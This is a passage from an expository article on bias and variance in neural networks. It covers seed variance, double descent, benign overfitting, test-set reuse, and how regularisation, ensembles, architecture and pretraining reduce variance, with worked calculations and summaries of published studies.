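Neal and colleagues also saw variance rise with depth. In plain networks it grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but those networks were hard to train beyond 20 layers, and their bias varied erratically. When the starting weights were chosen to keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer, bias fell with depth and variance rose slowly. In these networks, going from 25 to 200 layers raised the test error by only about 0.1 percentage points. Width lowers variance and depth raises it, although both add weights, so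 the number of weights alone cannot determine the variance.

Wrong labels have a clearer effect. When Yang and colleagues gave 10 or 20 per cent of the training images a random class, variance rose. With enough label noise, the hump in variance also produced a hump in the total error. Cutting the training set from 10,000 to 2,500 clean images raised both variance and bias.

Yang and colleagues also tested their ResNet34 networks on CIFAR-10 images degraded by 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and simulated weather. Bias and variance both rose, but most of the added error was bias. Networks trained on different halves of the data mostly failed on the corrupted images in the same way.

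### Variance under cross-entropy

Most classifiers and language models minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error. For one example, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It also splits into bias and variance, but around a different kind of average. For each class, average the logarithm of its probability over the trained copies, and take the exponential of the result. These numbers add up to some total Z, which is at most 1. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper set of probabilities, the average predictor π̄, and

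average loss = −log π̄(correct class) − log Z

The bias term is −log π̄(correct class), the loss of the average predictor. The variance term is −log Z, which equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between π̄ and the individual copies, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If all copies agree, Z is 1 and the variance is zero.

The two copies from before gave the correct class, cat, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If there is only one other class, the exponentials are about 0.671 for cat and 0.224 for the other class, so Z is about 0.894 and π̄ gives cat a probability of 0.75. With natural logarithms, the bias is about 0.288 and the variance about 0.112. Before rounding, they add up to about 0.399, which is the average of the two copies' losses, 0.105 and 0.693.

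The choice of loss can change whether bias or variance matters more. When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet34 with cross-entropy on 10,000 images per copy, bias still fell with width, but variance rose and then fell, and the rise was large enough that the total loss also rose before falling. With few repetitions, their method underestimates variance and overestimates bias for this loss, so the true share of variance was probably larger still.

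### Rerunning the same training on images

Researchers can measure seed variance by changing only the seed, which is much easier than collecting fresh data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Average test accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

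The best runs owed their high scores mostly to luck. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points. Mistakes on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97 per cent of networks would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did.

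This makes it possible to estimate how much the runs differ in accuracy on all future images of the same kind. Jordan calculated the variance that independent mistakes on a finite test set would produce and subtracted it from the observed variance. The table gives the remainder as a standard deviation in percentage points.

| Training and test | Spread in underlying accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.52 |
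| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.033 |
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 0.071 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings | 0.257 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.08 |

With full training and familiar test images, almost no spread in overall accuracy between runs remains. For the same networks, the spread is more than seven times as large on drawings as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and Jordan could not explain why. The result does not conflict with the finding that corruption mainly raises bias, because Jordan measured this spread, not the sources of error on each image.

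The larger version of BERT, a 2018 language model, was unstable when fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task) to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, and some runs failed badly. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) also reports significant variation between seeds on two collections of language tasks, both in average scores and in individual answers.

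Changing a single bit in the starting weights can make a network's predictions differ between training runs as much as changing the whole seed does. Summers and Dinneen found this and Jordan later confirmed it, although the effect depended on the length of training.

### Language models

Language models also vary more across seeds in their individual answers than in their average accuracy. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, where the loss had suddenly spiked during training. The answers of two models that differed only in their seed scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four equally popular answers, that means choosing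 the same answer about five times in eight. These models were small and did no better than guessing on the harder tests, so stronger models may well agree more.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five seeds from the same collection throughout training. The models' predictions became more alike while the models learned how common each word is, diverged as they began to use context, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster. The smallest models' predictions ended about as far apart as they had started, although the models' loss fell throughout training. Predictions differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

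Average loss varies little between seeds. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 in its loss on held-out text. Larger steps, or fewer examples per step, made the standard deviation up to three times as large.

Results on narrow tests vary more from seed to seed, even for bigger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a first phase of training on artificial data helps a model with 3 billion parameters. The effect on each category of general tasks had the same sign across all three seeds. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the scores of models trained without the first phase spanned 1.6 points.

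When training data is poor, the seed alone can determine whether training fails. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports four runs on deliberately corrupted text that differed only in their seed. Two of them diverged, meaning that their loss jumped and stayed high. On clean text, training did not diverge with any of 20 seeds.

All of these language-model experiments used the same body of text for every seed, so they do not measure sampling variance. They also compare only retrained models, but a single trained model can give different answers to the same question because it picks its words partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the cross-entropy decomposition to this variation within a single model. They found that the longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from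 inconsistency. The 1992 argument does not cover this variation, because the training set and the training seed stay the same.

### High compared with what

The variance of networks on natural images is usually moderate compared with their bias. Variance was larger than bias in the noisy wave task of 1992, but bias was larger in most of the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Their relative size depends partly on whether one compares probabilities or final decisions, because a small shift in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the decision.

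For final decisions between two classes, the share of variance follows from a regularity that Jordan takes from earlier work. If a fraction q of networks assign certain images to class A, then about a fraction q of those images really belong to A. The variance of the networks' votes is q(1 − q). The average vote is q, which misses the truth by 1 − q for the images in A and by q for the others, so the average squared bias is

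q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

The two terms are equal, and seed variance accounts for half of all mistakes. The same regularity implies that the variance of test accuracy between runs is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. Jordan tested this formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it fit almost perfectly. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, found that squared bias and variance were also approximately equal for each correctly classified image, so images with more of one had more of the other.

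Neural networks vary more with the random seed than simpler methods do. A regularised linear classifier has a single best solution, and Jordan found that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by less than 0.01 points between runs, compared with 0.15 points for the network. However, the linear classifier has a much larger bias.

Variance can also be large compared with the improvements researchers are trying to detect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy differed more between three seeds of one recipe than between any of the recipes or datasets tested. The seed had far less effect on the form of the reasoning, which was entirely in Greek and of similar length in all three runs.

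For the 1992 argument, the most important comparison is between the variation among trained networks and the range of functions they could have learned. If training chose at random among all the functions that fit the CIFAR-10 training set, two networks would agree on a new image about one time in ten. According to work that Jordan cites, two networks trained with different seeds disagree about as often as each one is wrong, which at 94.42 per cent accuracy is roughly one image in eighteen.

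## When a network that fits noise predicts badly, and when it does not

The harm from an exact fit to wrong labels depends on which functions training favours among those that fit the data. In linear regression, the favoured solution is known and the harm can be calculated.

### Linear regression with more parameters than examples

A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + … + w_p x_p, or w·x for short. Suppose that the p inputs are independent standard normal numbers, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the outputs follow some true weights β plus noise of variance σ². If the number of examples n is at least p, one set of weights has the lowest training error. If p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit every example exactly, noise included. Gradient descent that starts from zero and takes small enough steps then finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, for two reasons:

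- Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to w, so w is always a weighted sum of training inputs.
- Any other exact fit is w + v, where v·x = 0 for every training input. So v is perpendicular to w, and |w + v|² = |w|² + |v|².

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the expected error of this solution exactly. On top of the unavoidable σ², the noise in the training outputs adds

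σ² × p/(n − p − 1) when p is at most n − 2

σ² × n/(p − n − 1) when p is at least n + 2

and for the three values of p in between, the average is infinite. With 100 examples, the factor is about 1.0 at 50 parameters and 10 at 90. On the other side of the peak it is 11 at 110 parameters, 1.0 at 200 and only 0.11 at 1,000.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the peak by the effect of adding one example. Suppose a model with 100 weights already fits 99 examples. A new input has a squared length of about 100, but on average only 1 of that lies outside the directions that the earlier examples cover. The model can change its weights only in the one remaining direction without spoiling its earlier fits. Correcting an error e at the new example therefore takes a weight change with a squared length of about e², and far more if the uncovered part of the input is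 very short. With 1,000 weights, the uncovered part has a squared length of about 901, so a weight change with a squared length of about e²/901 is enough.

Fitting noise therefore does little harm to a very large model's predictions, but the model also misses most of the signal. Gradient descent leaves the weights at zero in every direction the n training inputs do not span, so on average the learned weights are n/p times the true ones. The resulting error is (1 − n/p)|β|², which is part bias and part variance. The table shows the errors, as multiples of the noise variance σ², for 100 examples and a signal |β|² of 5σ².

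| Parameters | Error due to noise | Error due to lost signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 5. The error comes down after the peak, but at very large p the model's predictions are all close to zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that under these assumptions the best model always has fewer parameters than examples.

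The same formulas imply that more data can make a model worse. Nakkiran's example has 1,000 parameters, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The expected error is 0.19 with 900 examples. With 990, it rises to 1.0, as bad as always predicting zero, because the extra data bring the model close to the peak. The error falls to 0.1 with about 1,100 examples.

### Structure that makes size useful

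Extra parameters help when they add information that the smaller model lacks. Belkin, Hsu and Xu considered an output that depends on 100 variables, with a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, and a model fitted to 40 examples. The model uses p of the variables, chosen at random, and the omitted ones act as additional noise. With no variables, the expected squared error on a new outcome is 1.04. The error rises without limit as p approaches 40, then falls to 0.67 when the model uses all 100 variables, the lowest error for any p.

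But making a model larger helps much less than knowing which variables matter. In a second version, the squared weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the model takes the variables in order of importance. Their formula then gives an error of about 0.12 with 14 variables and 0.67 with all 100. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat drew much the same lesson from elastic matching of digits.

Hastie and colleagues found a case where the largest models predict best. The output depends only on a few hidden quantities, and each input is a noisy reading of them, so adding inputs gives the model more readings of the same quantities. For natural choices of the settings, the error keeps falling as the model grows past the size at which it fits the training data exactly, and it is lowest when parameters vastly outnumber examples.

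Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out in general when the smallest-weight solution can fit all the noise and still predict almost as well as possible. They call this benign overfitting, although it hardly counts as overfitting in the usual sense. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Sort these variances from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂ and so on, set aside the first k, and define

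R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λ²ₖ₊₁ + λ²ₖ₊₂ + …)

If the remaining variances are all equal, R is simply the number of remaining directions. If a few of them dominate, R is smaller. The right k is the smallest one for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n times the largest of them. If this k is well below n, the harm from noise is, up to constant factors,

σ² × (k/n + n/R)

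Overfitting is benign only if there are few strong directions compared with the number of examples, and very many weak ones. Preserving the signal also requires the sum of all the variances, divided by the largest, to be small compared with the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions, and 100,000 weak directions that each have a ten-thousandth of the variance of a strong one, the harm from fitting noise is 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000, or 2 per cent of the noise variance, ignoring constants.

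Each training input has its own random component in the weak directions, nearly perpendicular to those of the other examples. The weights can fit an example's noise along this component with little effect on predictions for new inputs, which hardly overlap with it. The network still learns the signal because the signal lies mainly in the strong directions, which the examples cover many times over. In the earlier calculation all directions were equally strong, so signal and noise were not separated in this way.

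It is less clear how common such data are. Bartlett and colleagues found that for a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, the variance of the kth direction has to shrink at almost exactly one rate, slightly faster than 1/k. The conditions are much looser if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. They also warn that their theorem does not directly apply to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models, because it assumes independent components, which such networks lack.

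### Double descent in networks

In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) proposed that many learning methods follow the same curve as linear regression. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the whole training set, and then falls again. They named this pattern double descent, though *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the peak through decades of earlier work on linear models.

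One of their experiments used 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a network whose first layer was random and fixed. With 10,000 hidden features, the network fitted the training set exactly but was useless on new digits. With many more features, its test error fell below that of the best small network. The size of the output weights also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell, as the linear theory predicts.

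They saw a similar curve when they trained both layers by backpropagation on 4,000 digits. The threshold was at about 40,000 parameters (the number of examples times the number of outputs), which this network reaches with about 50 hidden units. By the same count, the 1992 digit networks, with 200 examples and ten outputs, would have crossed the threshold at seven or eight hidden units. Neal saw the networks' variance begin to fall at about that size, so Geman and colleagues may have had the second descent in their own data. However, they stopped training early, which tends to hide the peak.

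The count is only a rule of thumb. By this rule, fitting ImageNet would take about a billion parameters, yet an Inception network with a small fraction of that number fitted random labels for 95 per cent of the training images.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (*Deep Double Descent*, 2019) looked for the peak in modern networks. They trained the networks for up to 4,000 epochs, much longer than usual, and in some runs replaced some training labels with random wrong ones. CIFAR-100 in the table resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The transformers, which use the architecture behind today's language models, translated German to English or English to French.

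| Task and network | Wrong labels added | Peak as the model grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no, only a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10 or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10 or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, five-layer convolutional | none | yes | no |
| Translation, transformer | none | yes | no |

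Label noise made every form of the peak stronger, but a peak could sometimes occur without it. Nakkiran and colleagues think that noise matters because it makes the task harder for the model, and that a hard enough clean task has the same effect. The training algorithm also matters. A five-layer convolutional network trained on clean CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (random shifts and mirror images of the training photographs) had a peak with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent.

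To cover all these cases, they define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. They hypothesize that raising the effective complexity reduces test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may increase test error when the two are close. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network can go from well below the number of training examples to well above it in a single run. Its test error then falls, rises and falls again over the course of the run. With 10 per cent label noise, the error at the end was sometimes lower than at the first minimum. In a medium-sized network that can only just fit the data, test error falls and then rises, but does not fall again.

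Adding training examples moves the threshold towards larger models. For some sizes of transformer, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 German-English sentence pairs made the test loss worse. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise, using four times as many images did not help models near the threshold, but did help much smaller and much larger ones. These results are for models trained to completion. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw extra data make a model worse when they stopped training at the best moment.

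The hypothesis explains a lot after the fact but is hard to use for prediction, because it does not specify how close to the threshold is too close. The paper that proposed it acknowledges that the width of the critical range depends on the data and the training procedure in ways that are not fully understood.

The peak is rare in practice. Early stopping usually removes it, though ResNets on clean CIFAR-100 still had one. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. For language models, the likely reason is that they train on far more text than they can store. Unless the text repeats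 many times, they stay well below the threshold, where larger models do better anyway.

Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of complexity. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), larger models beyond the threshold can be more compressible than smaller ones that fit the training data equally well. In that sense, solutions become simpler during the second descent.

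### How much harm is left

Past the peak, a network that has fitted wrong labels often predicts well, but it would usually have predicted better without fitting them. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify methods by their error as a noisy training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value, catastrophic if the predictions become no better than guessing (or, for numerical outputs, if the error grows without limit), and tempered if the error settles in between. One-nearest-neighbour prediction is tempered, since its error on numerical outputs settles at twice the unavoidable noise.

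In one experiment, researchers trained wide ResNets to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. When the networks fitted all the labels, including the flipped ones, their error on correctly labelled test images levelled off above zero as the training data grew. That remaining error rose almost linearly with the share of flipped labels, by about one percentage point for each percentage point flipped. One-nearest-neighbour prediction is equally sensitive to flipped labels. Even when the correct answer was the same for every input, networks that fitted slightly noisy labels failed to learn it.

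Fitting noise does its harm late in training. In another test, a network had to learn a constant from noisy numbers. Its test error quickly came close to the best possible value and began to rise only when its training error fell below the noise level, which a network can achieve only by fitting noise. On photographs of the house numbers 0 and 1, networks whose training was stopped early were close to benign, even with many wrong labels.

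Mallinar and colleagues also calculated how much fitting noise harms kernel regression, a method that very wide networks approach when their weights barely change during training. It resembles linear regression on infinitely many features. The kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, determines how quickly the variances of these features shrink. If the variance of the i-th feature falls as 1/i^α, with α above 1, the excess error settles at (α − 1)σ². For wide ReLU networks with inputs from a d-dimensional surface, α is (d + 1)/d, so the excess is σ²/d, or 10 per cent of the noise variance in ten dimensions. A Gaussian kernel is catastrophic because its functions are so smooth that fitting one noisy point disturbs predictions over a wide area, whereas a ReLU network can limit the disturbance to nearby inputs. The derivation relies on approximations from physics, but the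 team's simulations agreed closely with it.

*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similar result for a simple classification task, in which overfitting in two-layer networks gradually changes from tempered to benign as the number of input dimensions increases. This helps reconcile the ResNet experiments with the theory of benign overfitting, much of which assumes at least as many dimensions as examples. CIFAR-10 does not meet that condition, since it has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each.

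*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) is directly relevant to the 1992 inference that flexible networks have high variance. It proves that, in deep networks whose weights can take only two values, overfitting is tempered both for the smallest network that fits a noisy training set and for one picked at random from those that fit. In these networks, at least, fitting the noise does not ruin prediction, even when the weights are picked at random from those that fit. Such a choice favors some functions over others, because some correspond to many more weight settings.

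Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size at most, and they did not rule out that a network's overfitting is benign or catastrophic on some realistic task. If test error generally rises in a straight line with label noise, as it did in their experiments, fitting the training data exactly adds little error where nearly all labels are right, as in most collections of photographs. It adds much more where outcomes depend partly on chance, because every training set then contains many misleading examples.

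### Adversarial training

Tiny changes to an image, chosen to mislead, can make an accurate classifier mislabel it. The usual defence is adversarial training, which at each step searches for the most damaging small change to every training image and trains the network on the changed images. Researchers measure success by robust error, the error on test images altered in the same way.

Overfitting happens much more easily in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Nakkiran and colleagues found a clear peak in robust test error as ResNets grew, even on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, where ordinary training had given only a plateau. This is probably because the network has to fit a neighbourhood around each image instead of a single point, which takes more capacity. A network that is easily large enough for ordinary training may therefore be close to the threshold for adversarial training.

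In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found that training for too long can also reduce robustness. Robust test error reached its minimum soon after the first reduction in step size and then rose for the rest of the run, while robust training error kept falling. Stopping at the minimum gave about as much robustness as several newer, more elaborate methods. Later work reduced the problem by averaging weights during training and by adding more images, including artificial ones.

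### Reusing a test set

Researchers can also overfit a test set without training on it. If they try many models and keep those with the best scores, some of the apparent progress is luck. By the 2010s, researchers had compared thousands of models on the same few image collections.

Choosing the model with the best test score overstates its accuracy only slightly when the test set is large. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 75 per cent has a standard deviation of about 0.19 percentage points. If 1,000 equally good models made independent mistakes, the best score among them would be about 0.6 points too high on average, and with a million models it would be about 0.9 points too high. The overestimate can be larger than this because researchers also design new models in response to earlier scores.

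In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether reuse of the ImageNet test set had inflated reported accuracy by following the original procedure to collect new test images. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. But the models kept nearly the same ranking, and improvements on the old test set came with even larger improvements on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, the most recent models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from years of feedback from the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the drop to the selection of the new images, which relied on noisy estimates of how readily people recognised each one. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

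## What reduces variance: regularisation, averaging, architecture and pretraining

Regularisation is anything in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Like any inductive bias, it can lower variance, but it adds bias when it does not suit the task. Averaging several trained networks, by contrast, lowers variance without changing bias.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss, so each training step also pulls every weight slightly towards zero. In linear regression, the effect depends on how well the data determine each direction in the space of weights. Choose the directions so that the inputs along them are uncorrelated in the training set. For one such direction, let λ be the sum of the squared inputs along it over all training examples, and let ŵ be the weight that fits the data best. Half the squared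 error then rises as ½λ(w − ŵ)² on either side of ŵ. If λ is large, even a small departure from ŵ is costly, so the data determine the weight well. Adding a penalty of ½αw² moves the minimum to

w = sŵ, where s = λ/(λ + α)

Suppose the true weight is β and the labels contain noise of variance σ². Then ŵ equals β on average and has variance σ²/λ, and the penalised weight has

squared bias = (1 − s)²β²,  variance = s²σ²/λ

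The table sets β, σ² and α to 1.

| | Well determined, λ = 100 | Poorly determined, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance without the penalty | 0.01 | 10 |
| Shrinkage factor s | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Squared bias with the penalty | 0.0001 | 0.83 |
| Variance with the penalty | 0.0098 | 0.08 |

In the poorly determined direction, the total error drops from 10 to 0.91, and almost all of the remaining error is bias. The best α is σ²/β² for any λ, so a single penalty suits every direction if the true weights are similar in size. In practice β and σ² are unknown, so people choose α by testing on held-out data.

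The sum of the factors s over all directions is the effective dimension, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* describes as the number of parameters the data determine. A model with ten directions like the first column and 90 like the second has 100 weights but an effective dimension of about 18. The penalty reduces its variance at the training inputs from σ²N/m, which is 100σ²/m here, to σ²/m times the sum of the squared factors, which is 10.5σ²/m. In a deep network, the curvature of the loss around the trained weights takes the place of λ. The analogy is loose because rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature without changing any prediction.

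### Early stopping

Early stopping shrinks the same directions by giving them too little time to move. If gradient descent starts from zero with step size η, the weight after t steps is

w = [1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ] ŵ

With a step size of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the factor in brackets is practically 1 for λ = 100 and 0.095 for λ = 0.1. Weight decay with α = 1 gave 0.99 and 0.091. In general, stopping after t steps acts much like weight decay with α = 1/(ηt), so doubling the number of steps is like halving the penalty. Bias falls and variance rises as training goes on, as Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat saw in their digit experiment.

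To decide when to stop training, people set aside part of the training data, measure the error on it every few epochs and keep the weights that gave the lowest error. The held-out error fluctuates, so a rule that stops at the first increase can stop much too soon. The method also leaves fewer examples for training.

### Augmentation and weight sharing

Many tasks have symmetries, and building them into a model can reduce its variance. For example, a photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat if everything in it moves a little to the left. Suppose the inputs to a linear model are the 1,024 pixels of a small image, and the true output stays the same when the image shifts in any direction, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite one. A linear function has this property only if all its weights are equal. A model with this constraint has one weight to learn instead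 of 1,024, so its variance falls from 1,024σ²/m to σ²/m. Its bias stays at zero because the true function also satisfies the constraint.

Data augmentation can reach the same answer without constraining the model. If the training set includes every shifted copy of each image, with its original label, then shifting a set of weights does not change its training error. If only one set of weights minimises that error, shifting it by any amount must leave it unchanged, so its weights are all equal.

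Data augmentation usually trains a deep network on a random sample of shifted, cropped and mirrored images, and the network learns the symmetries only approximately. The copies are not independent examples, since they all share any error in the original image's label. Assuming a false symmetry adds bias, as when mirroring turns the letter b into a d.

Convolutional networks build the symmetry into their layers. A fully connected layer that turns a 32-by-32 image into a 32-by-32 map of features needs 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. If each unit is connected to only a 3-by-3 patch, the layer needs 9,216 weights, ignoring the image's borders. If all units also share the same weights, it needs only nine. When the image shifts, the map shifts with it. Unlike the linear model with equal weights, such a layer can still detect edges and textures, and later layers can combine them.

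*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* describes residual pathway priors, a method that builds a symmetry into a network but penalises departures from it instead of forbidding them. This often worked as well as a strict constraint when the symmetry was exact, and significantly better when it was only approximate or absent.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Transformers make weaker assumptions about images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut photographs into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. Every patch can influence every other from the first layer, and the network starts training with no information about which patches are neighbours.

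Researchers pretrained vision transformers on three labelled image collections, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and compared them with convolutional ResNets. With 1.3 million pretraining images, the ResNets did better, and a transformer with 307 million parameters did worse than one with 86 million, even though weight decay and two other forms of regularisation had been tuned. With 14 million images, the two transformers were about equal. With 303 million, the larger one was better and the transformers overtook the ResNets. The best transformer reached 88.55 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54 for a large ResNet that took about four times as much computing to pretrain.

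The three collections differ in more than size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the largest one. They used the same settings throughout, with early stopping, and compared networks that needed similar amounts of computation. With 9 million images, a small transformer did much worse than a 50-layer ResNet, but with 90 million or more it did better. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal.

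The transformers learned some of the structure that convolution builds in. After training, the codes that mark each patch's position were most similar for neighbouring patches and showed a recognisable pattern of rows and columns. Some units in the early layers combined information only from nearby patches. The team attributed the transformers' poor results on small datasets to overfitting. This is consistent with an explanation based on variance, but the team measured only accuracy and did not separate bias from variance.

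Later work showed that the crossover point depends heavily on the training recipe. Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter vision transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone and reached 83.1 per cent, compared with about 78 per cent for the 2020 team's network of that size. The gain came largely from stronger augmentation and regularisation. In 2021, Andreas Steiner and colleagues found that augmentation and regularisation, combined with more computing, could make up for using a tenth of the data.

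Convolutional networks also kept improving with scale. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues pretrained them on about four billion images and matched vision transformers trained with similar compute, reaching up to 90.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The 2020 result is therefore specific to the networks and training recipes compared in that study. Convolution compensates for scarce data and does not seem to limit performance when data are plentiful.

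### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several trained models. Suppose that K networks each have variance v at some input, and that the correlation between any two of them is r. The variance of their sum consists of K variances v and K(K − 1) covariances rv. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

[Kv + K(K − 1)rv] / K² = rv + (1 − r)v/K

With v = 1, r = 0.4 and K = 8, the ensemble's variance is 0.4 + 0.6/8 = 0.475. Adding more networks cannot reduce it below 0.4. The bias does not change, because the ensemble's average prediction over all training sets and seeds equals that of a single network.

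Averaging networks that differ only in their seed reduces the seed variance, (1 − r)v, but not the sampling variance, rv, because the networks all learned from the same training set. In the earlier numerical example, the sampling variance was 4 and the seed variance 1, so r is 0.8. An ensemble of eight has a variance of 4.125, only a little below the 5 of a single network. Averaging very wide networks helps less, because most of their seed variance has already disappeared.

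In the 1992 wave experiment, the average of 100 networks came close to the true surface, but each network had its own training set. With only one training set, the nearest equivalent is to draw new sets from it with replacement, as Neal and colleagues did to measure variance. Averaging networks trained on these sets can smooth out abrupt changes caused by single examples, but each network misses some of the examples, which can increase its bias.

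For classification, we can estimate the gain from voting using the regularity that Jordan tested. Suppose that 80 per cent of networks assign a group of images to class A rather than class B, and that 80 per cent of those images do belong to A. A single network is wrong when it predicts A for an image of B or B for an image of A, which happens in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of cases. A majority vote of many networks always predicts A, so it is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If the networks split evenly, voting does not help.

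An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much computation to run as one network. A method that needs less computation averages the weights from different points in one training run and keeps a single network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* connects this method to the discovery that paths of almost zero training loss join separately trained networks. Networks along such a path make different predictions on new inputs, so there is some variation to average out. But the paths are usually curved, and a straight average of two unrelated networks' weights often works badly.

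### Pretraining

Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before fine-tuning it on the task of interest. It gives the network a learned preference among solutions. With weight decay or early stopping from zero, a direction that the data determine poorly stays near zero. If training starts from a pretrained weight w₀ instead, the weight stays near w₀, and the squared bias becomes

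(1 − s)²(β − w₀)²

In the poorly determined direction of the earlier table, the squared bias was 0.83 with the weight starting from zero. If pretraining has brought the weight to 0.8, close to its true value of 1, the squared bias falls to 0.03 and the variance stays at 0.08. If pretraining has left the weight at −1, the squared bias rises to 3.3. This linear calculation is only a guide to deep networks, but it explains why pretraining helps most when there are few task examples and can do harm when the pretraining data are unsuitable.

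In 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder measured how much labelled data pretraining saves in text classification. They pretrained a language model on Wikipedia and fine-tuned it to classify film reviews and news articles. With 100 labelled examples, it did as well as a model trained from scratch on 10 times as many reviews or 20 times as many articles. When they also trained the model on unlabelled texts from the task, the factors rose to 50 and 100.

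Pretraining helps less as the data for the task increase. In 2018, Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár trained networks to locate objects in about 118,000 photographs. Networks trained from scratch took longer but eventually matched those pretrained on ImageNet, even with only a tenth of the photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the networks trained from scratch did much worse.

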